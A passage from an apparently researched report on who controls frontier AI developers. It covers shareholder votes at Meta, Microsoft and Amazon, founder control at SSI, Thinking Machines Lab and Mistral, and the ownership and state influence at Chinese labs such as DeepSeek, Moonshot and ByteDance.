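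Zuckerberg's votes did not decide any of these four results. Two-thirds of the other votes also went against the data proposal, and nearly four-fifths went against the one on chatbots. His votes did defeat a 2026 proposal that would have reduced his own power by giving every Meta share one vote. It received 26.5% of all votes but 85.2% of those cast by other shareholders. NorthStar, which sponsored the proposal, put outside support for the previous year's version at 88%, though subtracting his votes in the same way gives about 82.5%.

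The data proposals called for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, sponsored the one at Meta. Meta's board replied that its audit and privacy committee already oversaw the matter and that the company explained its practices in its privacy policy. An almost identically worded proposal won 10.79% of the vote at Amazon in 2025, according to *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, a page kept by the investor network PRI. Support among Meta's outside shareholders was therefore more than twice that at Microsoft and about three times that at Amazon. Those shareholders may trust Meta less with data, or may be more willing to cast a protest vote when they know it cannot win.

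The human rights proposal at Microsoft came closest to addressing harm to outsiders. It concerned possible misuse of the company's AI and cloud services by customers, including armed forces. It is on the ballot again on December 8, 2026, and its sponsors now hold more than $300 million of stock, up from $80 million. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that Microsoft's first review missed the Israeli military's use of its cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. A second review confirmed this use after journalists had reported it.

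Amazon's shareholders voted on another AI proposal in 2025, from the American trade union federation AFL-CIO. ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025) describes it as a request for an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees oversaw AI's risks to human rights. GeekWire reported that the board opposed the proposal and shareholders rejected it. A proposal from Amazon employees about the effect of AI data centres on the company's climate promises received more support, with 23.2% of the vote.

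Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals for 2026. None was about the risks of AI systems themselves, although one again concerned data centres and the climate. All four failed, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth*. The ballot may understate investors' interest, because Amazon left some proposals off it. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) carries an appeal that blamed the omissions on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which also oversees human rights.

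Shareholders may find it harder to put AI proposals to a vote in future. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission is moving to end federal oversight of such votes. Microsoft has agreed to keep its shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027.

None of the proposals at these companies addressed catastrophic misuse or the loss of control over a model. Investors have mostly asked about privacy, human rights and energy, where they can point to fines, press reports or electricity use. They would have less evidence to cite for a danger that has not yet cost the company anything.

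### How Inflection AI's staff moved to Microsoft

Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a legal duty to consider the public. It made the chatbot Pi and raised more than $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft. In March 2024 Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 employees left to start Microsoft AI. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

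Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence from Inflection and hired most of the people who could build a frontier model, instead of buying the company. A merger, or a sale of nearly all Inflection's assets, would normally have needed a stockholder vote, but the licence and the hiring did not. Employees could resign whenever they liked, and almost all agreements that stop people from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where Inflection was based. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation and turned to selling AI to businesses, but the employees who left had joined a company with no duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

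The balancing duty gave nobody a good way to prevent Microsoft from hiring Inflection's staff and licensing its technology. The duty binds a PBC's directors but does not apply to employees who move to another company. Inflection's directors could have refused the licence, but the staff might have left anyway, leaving the company with neither a team nor Microsoft's money. The directors could easily defend accepting as a fair balance. Inflection reportedly used the payment to return its investors' money with a modest profit, so the stockholders, who alone could have sued over the duty, had little reason to complain.

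Hoffman was on both sides of the deal, as an Inflection co-founder and a Microsoft director, and his venture firm, Greylock, had also invested in Inflection. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology together amounted to a merger, but cleared it because it was unlikely to harm competition. The test did not cover what happened to Inflection's public purpose, because the authority's job was to protect competition.

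The people who moved may have kept their ideals. Suleyman has promised that Microsoft will build "humanist superintelligence", AI that stays under human control and serves people. As head of a division, he can pursue that aim only as long as Nadella agrees. If Nadella changes his mind, Suleyman can argue or resign, and staff who object can look for another employer, as they did in 2024.

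## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral: private companies run by their founders

Unlike the head of Microsoft's AI division, the founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and the French company Mistral have no chief executive above them. Their companies are private, as xAI was before SpaceX bought it, and none is known to have a foundation or trust with power over its board.

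Two of these founders were involved in OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who runs SSI, was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman. Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines Lab, was OpenAI's chief technology officer and replaced Altman as chief executive for a few days.

Private companies disclose little about who controls them. In this table, "documented" means that the company or an investor has stated the fact publicly.

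| | Documented | Only reported | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | The name Safe Superintelligence Inc.; a single stated goal; Nvidia's investment of July 2026 | $5 billion from Nvidia; a $32 billion valuation in 2025 | State of incorporation; any benefit status; board seats; votes per share |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The name Thinking Machines Lab, Inc.; Nvidia's investment of March 2026 | Public benefit status; Murati's deciding board vote; staff votes delegated to her; a $5 billion round in preparation | State of incorporation; whether the final terms match the reported ones; whether the new round has closed |
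| Mistral | A French simplified joint-stock company; €3 billion raised in September 2026; ASML's stake of about 11% a year earlier | – | ASML's present stake; votes per share; whether the founders hold a majority |

### One aim and no product

Safe Superintelligence says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe AI system far more capable than people. It had no revenue in July 2026 and did not intend to sell AI products soon, according to 凤凰网科技's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested a first product might be close.

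Nothing SSI has published makes this aim legally binding. Most American start-ups have charters that let them carry on any lawful business. If SSI's charter does too, its directors could switch the company to selling chatbots, and no shareholder could sue on the ground that it had abandoned its purpose.

Under Delaware law, which most such start-ups choose, SSI could become a public benefit corporation (PBC) or adopt a charter that limits it to a stated purpose. Section 124 of the state's corporation law lets a stockholder ask a court to stop a company from acting outside such a limit. SSI has not said that it has become a PBC or limited its purpose in its charter.

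The aim also looks less fixed than it does on SSI's website. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI might not go straight to superintelligence, partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI along the way. He may be right, and gradual release could be safer, but outsiders cannot know whether anyone at SSI could have overruled him.

Investors have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has no product to sell. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel took part in its first $1 billion round in 2024, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By February 2025 the venture firm Greenoaks was planning to invest $500 million (Fortune, 2025), and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* gives the valuation after that round as $32 billion. Nvidia invested an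 undisclosed sum in July 2026, which press reports put at $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Even the total SSI has raised is unclear. 凤凰网科技 cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that SSI had raised $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, but the two earlier rounds add up to only about $3 billion.

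### Daniel Gross leaves

SSI's first chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in June 2025. Sutskever took over, and the third founder, Daniel Levy, became president. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company first, and Sutskever had refused.

That refusal is probably the best evidence that founder control can protect SSI's aim. A board dominated by investors would have found it much harder to turn down a generous offer for a company without revenue. But Meta still hired one of the three founders, much as Microsoft hired Inflection's staff without buying the company.

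Gross's exit left one fewer person at the top who could disagree with Sutskever. How it affected voting control depends on terms that SSI has not disclosed. Start-up founders usually earn their shares over four years, and the company can take back the unearned shares of a founder who leaves early. On those terms, Gross would have kept about a quarter of his shares after a year, and the other two founders' votes would have counted for more. Without such terms, he could still hold a large block of SSI shares while working for a competitor. He also had a stake through NFDG, the fund he ran with Nat Friedman, which invested in SSI's first funding round, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Co-Founder's Safe Superintelligence Raises $1 Billion Amid AI Funding Frenzy*.

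### Murati's vote at Thinking Machines Lab

When Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, eWeek and other outlets described it as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The company's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026) call it "Thinking Machines Lab, Inc.", but it could still be a PBC, because Delaware does not require a PBC to say so in its name. A private PBC that leaves this out must tell anyone who buys new shares from it that it is a PBC, so the company's investors should know whether it is one.

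That legal form would make the company unusual. The Information found that only 4 of the 96 American start-ups in its database of generative AI companies were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer at Sidley Austin, said such structures "create friction for investors".

According to documents that The Information described in spring 2025, Murati's vote on the board would count for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. These were terms offered to potential investors, and the company has not confirmed that the final agreement contains them.

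If there are *n* other directors with one vote each, Murati has *n* + 1 votes out of 2*n* + 1. On a board of five, for example, she would have five votes of nine. She would still have a majority alone however many directors investors added. Fortune (2025) judged that this gives her more control than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Zuckerberg can replace directors who vote against him, but Murati could outvote hers without replacing anyone.

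Delaware law permits this. Under Section 141, a charter can give one director more votes than another, and any legal requirement for a majority of directors then means a majority of their votes. Fortune noted that Murati might be able to choose not to vote, but under the default rules this would not leave the decision to the other directors, because a resolution needs a majority of the votes present at the meeting. If she attended a meeting of that five-person board and abstained, her colleagues would have only four of the nine votes present, and the resolution would fail. If she stayed away, they would not have a quorum. They could decide without her only if the company's charter or bylaws had changed these rules.

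Murati's extra votes would not, however, help her clear a contract between Thinking Machines Lab and another business of her own, because Delaware's safe harbour for conflicts of interest depends on approval by directors who have no stake in the deal.

Murati's board vote lasts only while she is a director, and shareholders normally elect the directors. According to press reports from 2025, founding staff delegated their shareholder votes to her. In the company's first large round that summer, investors led by Andreessen Horowitz put in about $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). That would have given them about a sixth of the company, so Murati and her staff could have outvoted them easily even with one vote per share. The special terms matter more once new investors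 have diluted the founders, or if the staff turn against her.

In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). A stockholder in Delaware can usually revoke a proxy, the document that lets someone else vote their shares, and it lapses after three years unless it provides for longer. A proxy can be irrevocable only if the person who holds it has a legally recognised interest in the shares or the company. If the staff signed ordinary proxies, those who left could revoke them.

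If the company is a PBC, Murati would also have the deciding vote on how to balance investors' interests against the public's. To sue over that balance, shareholders would need to hold 2% of the shares, worth $800 million at a $40 billion valuation.

### Mistral and the French SAS

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), or simplified joint-stock company, the usual form for French start-ups. French law requires an SAS to have a president but leaves almost everything else about its management to its articles, the French counterpart of a charter. The articles can specify who appoints the president, whether there is a board, how many votes each share carries and whether a shareholder needs permission to sell.

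Shareholders must still decide some matters together, including new share issues, mergers, dissolution and the annual accounts. Until November 2024 it was unclear whether an SAS could let a minority of votes pass such a resolution. That month the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled on a company whose articles let a third of the votes pass a resolution even if the rest opposed it. It held that a resolution always needs at least a majority of the votes cast. Founders who own a minority of the shares can still reach that majority if their shares carry enough extra votes.

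How Mistral's founders have used this freedom is not widely known. Shareholders in French start-ups also sign a private agreement that can matter as much as the articles. Mensch therefore may not control Mistral as firmly as Murati reportedly controls Thinking Machines Lab.

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025. ASML said it would hold about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee, which it described as an advisory role. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion including the new money. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung as the lead investor and ASML among the existing shareholders who took part, but gives no stakes. The new shares came to at most 14% of the company, so Samsung has less than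 that. ASML would have had to spend roughly €330 million to stay at 11%. If it bought only a few shares, it now has between 9% and 10%.

Mistral has also raised public money. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as one co-lead. Luxembourg's government and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, also invested. The French state has another power that does not depend on owning shares. Because AI is on its list of critical technologies, an investor from outside Europe generally needs the economy minister's approval to take more than 25% of the votes in a company like Mistral. The minister would use this power to protect France's security and independence, but it would do little to stop a French founder from taking risks with AI.

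### France's mission companies

Since 2019 French law has required every company's managers to consider the social and environmental effects of its business. A company can go further and write a statement of purpose, a *raison d'être*, into its articles. It can also become a *société à mission*, or mission company, which means that it must

- adopt a statement of purpose and specific social and environmental goals in its articles;
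- set up a mission committee, separate from its management and with at least one employee on it, to report each year on progress;
- let an independent body check regularly whether it is pursuing the goals;
- declare its status to the commercial register.

A Delaware PBC has no such committee and needs no outside check. French law also lets more people go to court, because a public prosecutor or any interested person can bring a case when a company breaks the conditions. The court can order the company to stop calling itself a mission company, but it cannot use this procedure to make the company pursue the mission.

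Mistral does not present itself as a mission company. In its September announcement, it promises customers control over their data, models and computing, but does not mention a statement of purpose in its articles of association. Mensch has described listing the company's shares as the plan. Mistral would first have to become a different kind of company, because an SAS cannot offer shares to the general public, and its founders would then have to renegotiate some of the freedom they have now.

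### What limits the founders

Investors in private companies usually negotiate the right to veto a sale of the company, new shares that rank ahead of theirs and charter changes that harm them. These rights belong to shareholders, so a founder's votes on the board do not override them. Delaware confirmed in 2024 that a company may also promise shareholders by contract not to take certain decisions without their consent. The vetoes protect the value of the investors' shares, but an investor can also use one to bargain for something else, for example by agreeing to a new share issue only if the founder launches a product earlier.

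The need for money probably restrains these founders more than any veto. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. In September Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported talks for Nvidia to supply about half of a similar sum. If $40 billion is the value before the investment, $2.5 billion would buy Nvidia less than 6% of the company. But Thinking Machines Lab (2026) also plans to run at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems. Murati would therefore depend on Nvidia for both capital and chips, and her five votes out of nine would not help her much if Nvidia sent the chips elsewhere.

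Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have invested in all three companies.

The other limit on founders' control is that staff can leave. Стаценко reports that a third of Thinking Machines Lab's team has left, some of them for Meta. Murati's control let her appoint a new chief technology officer at once, but no voting arrangement could have kept the previous one. SSI is more vulnerable to departures because only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July, and it has no product that would bring in money if it had to rebuild its team.

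Staff and suppliers can therefore stop a founder, but not necessarily for safety reasons. Employees may leave because a rival pays better, and Nvidia may prefer the customer that buys the most chips.

### Control without a mission

Founders argue that they need control because investors are impatient. Venture funds generally have to return their investors' money within about ten years, so a company that wants to spend that long on research, or to hold back a dangerous system, needs someone who can say no to the funds. SSI has gone more than two years without a product and turned Meta down, and an ordinary investor-led board might well have prevented both.

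But the protection applies to any decision the founder makes, including a change of mind. Sutskever can use it to keep a dangerous model in the laboratory or to release one early. He could also sell the company next year if his investors agreed. Anthropic's founders also control the general vote, but they share power with its trust. Little is known even about who would take control of SSI, Thinking Machines Lab or Mistral if a founder died or left.

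Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). If her company adopted the terms it showed investors, its board is not much of a check on her. She may believe that power is safer with her than with her investors, and she may be right, but the public would still be relying on her character.

Founders with this much control could bind themselves by writing a purpose into the charter and giving an outsider the right to enforce it. Harper's point about friction explains why an ordinary start-up would not bother. It is a poor excuse for SSI, because investors who put billions of dollars into a company with no product and no date for one would probably have accepted a purpose clause too.

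## Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance

China's frontier developers have no common legal form. They differ greatly in where their parent company is incorporated and who votes its shares. The Future of Life Institute describes DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies, which is accurate but leaves out these differences.

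| Developer | Company whose shares investors own | Status in December 2026 | Who has the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Mainland limited liability company | Private; preparing to list in Shanghai | Its founder, nearly all of them |
| Moonshot (Kimi models) | Mainland joint-stock company since July 2026 | Private; has filed to list in Hong Kong | Not disclosed |
| Zhipu (GLM models) | Mainland joint-stock company | Listed in Hong Kong | One vote per share; founders' group has about 30% |
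| MiniMax | Cayman Islands company | Listed in Hong Kong | Founders' shares carry extra votes |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Cayman Islands company | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | One vote per share; a partnership nominates most directors |
| ByteDance (Doubao models) | Cayman Islands company | Private | Its founder, reportedly more than half |

### How an offshore parent controls a Chinese company by contract

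Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses. Foreigners can generally own no more than half of a company that needs a telecoms licence for its online services, and none of an online news publisher. But Chinese founders wanted dollars from American venture funds and, later, listings in New York or Hong Kong. Since about 2000, many of them have used a variable interest entity (VIE), a term borrowed from American accounting rules. The usual arrangement has five steps.

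1. The founders set up a parent company, usually in the Cayman Islands, and sell shares in it to foreign investors.
2. The parent owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary on the mainland. Foreigners may own this subsidiary because it does no restricted business.
3. Chinese citizens, often the founders themselves, own a separate mainland company, the VIE. It holds the licences and runs the restricted business.
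4. The mainland subsidiary signs contracts with the VIE and its owners. The VIE pays its profits to the subsidiary as service fees. The owners give the subsidiary their votes, pledge their shares to it as security and grant it an option to buy them.
5. Because the contracts give the parent control and most of the profit, accounting rules let it report the VIE's revenue as its own.

A foreign shareholder therefore owns part of a Cayman company, with any cash and subsidiaries it has, but no part of the VIE. If the VIE's owners broke the contracts, the parent would have to enforce them in China, where a court or arbitrator might hold that the contracts evade the limits on foreign ownership.

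Alibaba's investors learned about this risk in 2011. Alibaba had moved its payments business, Alipay, to a company controlled by its founder, Jack Ma, and then ended the contracts that tied Alipay to the group. Yahoo, which owned about 40% of Alibaba, complained that it had found out afterwards. Ma said China's central bank would not license a payments company under foreign control. Foreign shareholders had been unable to stop the transfer, but the two sides settled within months on terms that gave Alibaba a share of Alipay's future value.

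Such disputes are rare. Hundreds of companies have used VIEs for more than two decades, and in 2023 China's securities regulator set up a filing procedure for overseas listings that is open to companies with VIEs. Founders have a strong reason to honour the contracts because most of their wealth is usually in the parent's shares. The arrangement is weakest where the Chinese government objects to foreign control, as it might in AI.

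### Moonshot moves its parent to the mainland

In 2026 Beijing began to discourage offshore parents altogether, whether they owned their mainland businesses outright or used VIEs. These "red-chip" companies are registered abroad, mainly in tax havens, but control businesses in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). Li's *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (2026) reports that by June tighter scrutiny of foreign capital was already pushing companies to unwind these structures. In November the securities regulator told some law firms that it would not approve red-chip companies' plans to list outside the mainland, according to unnamed sources in the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried.

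New rules on outbound investment affect the same companies. China Briefing's *China ODI Regulations 2026* (2026) lists consequences for offshore holding companies, employee share plans and the registration Chinese residents must make with the foreign exchange regulator when they set up a company abroad.

Moonshot changed its structure during this campaign. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, and it raised dollars through an offshore company. Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024 says the group paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Later funding rounds have diluted that stake. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists other investors including Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China.

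The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company before it could file. On July 29, 2026, Moonshot's Beijing company became a joint-stock company, the form a mainland business needs to sell shares to the public. 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记 市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司* (2026) adds that the Beijing company registered Zhang Yutong as a director the same day. In September, 证券时报's *月之暗面注册资本增至1157.53万元 增幅达417.09%* reported that its registered capital had since risen from 2.24 million yuan to 11.58 million. An increase that large could mean that offshore investors were receiving shares in the mainland company, though companies also convert reserves into capital before a listing.

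Moonshot was also bringing in several important state-backed investors in the hope of getting approval for a listing, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026). China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, had already taken part in a $2 billion funding round in May. The regulator's power to refuse the listing affected Moonshot's ownership more than any shareholder's votes are known to have done.

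Moonshot filed to list in Hong Kong in early September and hoped to raise $3 billion. A week later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that the company was also considering Shanghai, because it needed cash and Hong Kong had a long queue of applicants. The founders' share of the votes is still unknown because the filing is confidential. The registry reports list Yang, Zhou Xinyu and an investment fund among the shareholders, but give no percentages.

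### DeepSeek: outside money, but almost no outside votes

DeepSeek never took foreign venture capital through an offshore parent, so it did not need to move. Liang Wenfeng set up its operating company in Hangzhou in July 2023 and paid for its research with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. High-Flyer is connected to DeepSeek because Liang controls both firms, but it is not a registered shareholder. Investors in High-Flyer's funds therefore have no claim on DeepSeek.

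DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that Liang put in a controlling share. He supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan raised, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. A second round in the autumn reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) values the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after that round and notes that DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised.

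The company registry shows more about who controls DeepSeek than is usual for a private company. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists five shareholders after a registration change on November 17.

| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Chengen, a limited partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a limited partnership | 17.27% | 31 investors from the second round |
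| Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership | 7.04% | Outside investors from the first round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The Chinese state |

In a limited partnership, limited partners put in nearly all the money and share the profits, while a managing partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership owns. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that one company, Hangzhou Chengce, manages both investor partnerships. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, which contributed 0.0001% of the newer partnership's capital.

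It seems very likely that Liang controls 99.6% of the votes in DeepSeek, with the state fund holding the rest. Commentators have tended to measure his control by his much lower economic interest, which IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts at about 67.42%. His own shares and those of the two investor partnerships add up to 49.9% of the votes. The 67.42% figure implies that he also owns about 84% of Ningbo Chengen, which holds another 49.7%, and he very likely directs those votes too.

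He can also keep raising money without losing control, as long as new investors join through partnerships he manages. This has much the same effect as Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, without requiring a special class of stock. The partnership agreements are unpublished, but they may limit his power by letting investors replace the managing partner in some circumstances, such as after fraud.

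Investors accepted these terms because demand for the shares was so high. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that DeepSeek vetted the people behind the funds and rejected at least one of them, that it gave investors little information, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was nothing to negotiate. Some industrial companies had to invest in a venture fund, which invested in the partnership that owns shares in DeepSeek, so they hold their stakes through two intermediaries.

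A shareholder in a Chinese limited liability company can inspect its minutes and accounts, and can sue directors on the company's behalf, however small the stake. The state fund has these rights directly. Tencent's second-round investment gives it an indirect interest in about 1.65% of DeepSeek, four times the fund's stake, but Tencent is a partner in Hangzhou Chengyan and not a registered shareholder of DeepSeek, so it lacks them. It could ask Hangzhou Chengyan's manager, which is Liang's own company, to act. If the manager neglects to, Chinese partnership law lets a limited partner sue on the partnership's behalf.

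A stock market listing would bring some outside supervision. 郑 cites a source who confirmed that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. At least a third of a mainland-listed company's directors must be independent. STAR also accepts companies whose founders have extra votes, so Liang could probably keep control even if the investors held their shares directly.

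### Zhipu and MiniMax: two kinds of Hong Kong company

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. Investors who bought both got quite different rights.

Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed in Hong Kong as a mainland joint-stock company. Its Hong Kong shares, called H shares, are shares in the Chinese company itself, not in a Cayman parent. Each share has one vote. The founders and the partnerships they control held about a third of the votes before the listing, and the new shares reduced this to about 30%.

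Zhipu's founders have much weaker control than Liang has. Other shareholders could outvote them by acting together, though they would need to be unusually well organised. The founders have more power over changes to the articles of association, the Chinese counterpart of a charter, because these require two-thirds of the votes cast. A group with 30% of all votes can therefore block a change whenever fewer than nine-tenths of the shares are voted.

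Several of Zhipu's shareholders are state-linked. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu announced investments from state-owned companies in the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, worth about 1.8 billion yuan in total. Chinese cities compete to attract technology companies and often invest in return for the company opening an office or subsidiary locally. The three cities have different local interests and do not form a single bloc, although all of them answer to the Chinese Communist Party.

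MiniMax's parent is a Cayman company with weighted voting rights, Hong Kong's term for dual-class shares. The exchange's rules at the time of the listing limited founders' shares to ten votes each. Holders of those shares had to sit on the board and together own at least 10% of the company when it listed. With exactly 10% and ten votes a share, they would have slightly more than half of the vote.

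Hong Kong limits those extra votes more tightly than American exchanges do. A founder's shares drop to one vote each when the founder dies, leaves the board or transfers them, whereas Anthropic's founders' share may continue after the people who now control it die. Every share also carries one vote on certain questions, including changes to the company's constitution and the appointment or removal of independent directors. MiniMax's founders can therefore decide most company matters, but they cannot use their extra votes to choose the independent directors who are supposed to oversee them.

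Alibaba owned about an eighth of MiniMax when it listed and has also invested in Zhipu and Moonshot. It competes with all three.

### Alibaba: a partnership that nominates the board

Alibaba's Qwen team is a corporate division, like Meta's AI laboratory. In 2023, Alibaba planned to turn its cloud business into a separate listed company, which might have changed the team's position. It dropped the plan that November and blamed American restrictions on chip exports.

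Alibaba's parent is a Cayman company. It uses VIEs for businesses that need restricted licences but owns the subsidiaries that bring in most of its revenue. Every share has one vote. Even so, shareholders have less choice over the board than at Microsoft or Amazon, because the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers and founders, has the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the directors.

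Shareholders still vote on each nominee. If they reject one, the Partnership can appoint somebody else to the seat until the next annual meeting, so a hostile majority can keep rejecting the Partnership's candidates but cannot fill those seats itself. Removing the Partnership's nomination right from the articles takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so anyone with slightly more than 5% of those votes can block the change.

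The Partnership had 17 members when Alibaba published its 2025 annual report. It chooses its own new members, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and each needs the approval of three-quarters of the existing partners. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, Alibaba's partners must own company stock. The two bodies also have different aims. Alibaba presents the Partnership as a way to preserve its culture and its mission "to make it easy to do business anywhere". That mission does not oblige partners to nominate directors who would hold back a dangerous model.

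### ByteDance: a founder without an office

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is also a Cayman company, but it is privately held. TikTok says international investors own about 60% of ByteDance, its founders 20% and its employees 20%. According to press reports, founder Zhang Yiming holds more than half of the votes, which would require his shares to carry extra votes. ByteDance has not published a charter or shareholder list that would confirm this.

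Zhang stepped down as chief executive and chairman in 2021. If the reports are right, he can still replace most of the board, and through it the chief executive. That would give him final authority over ByteDance's AI models without holding any office that would oblige him to explain his decisions.

### Party organisations and state shareholdings

Any discussion of who controls these companies has to include the Chinese Communist Party, and much of the commentary does not distinguish what the law requires from what observers suspect.

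Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations in companies and requires companies to give them the conditions they need for their activities. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full Party members should have one. Alibaba and ByteDance have had Party committees for years. In a private company, the committee's job under the Party's constitution is to guide and supervise the company's compliance with the law, lead its trade union and carry out Party policy. The Company Law does not give it a seat on the board or a veto. A different rule, Article 170, applies to companies in which the state is the investor, a category that includes none of the six developers here. It gives the Party organisation a leading role and has it discuss major business decisions.

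State shareholdings also differ in the rights they carry. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in the second round. By 智东西's percentages, the stakes connected with China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life total about a quarter of the investors' partnership, or a little over 4% of DeepSeek, but they came with no votes. 杨 learned that at least one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure.

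The National AI Industry Investment Fund was the only outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round to get votes, and it held about 0.28% in July, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). It has since bought more and now holds 0.39%. That is too little to win a vote, but the fund can read the company's books, and few directors would ignore its views.

In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, which runs Douyin, and got one of its three board seats. Western commentators call such stakes "golden shares". ByteDance has said that the deal was necessary for a Chinese news licence and has no effect on its business abroad. The other two directors can outvote this director, who nonetheless hears the company's plans and represents the authority that can suspend its products. A similar fund took 1% of an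 Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

That authority does not depend on shares. In 2018 regulators closed a ByteDance joke-sharing app, and Zhang apologised publicly, promised to build "socialist core values" into the company's technology and hired thousands more censors. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alipay's owner, two days before trading was due to begin. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations, whoever owns them, to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

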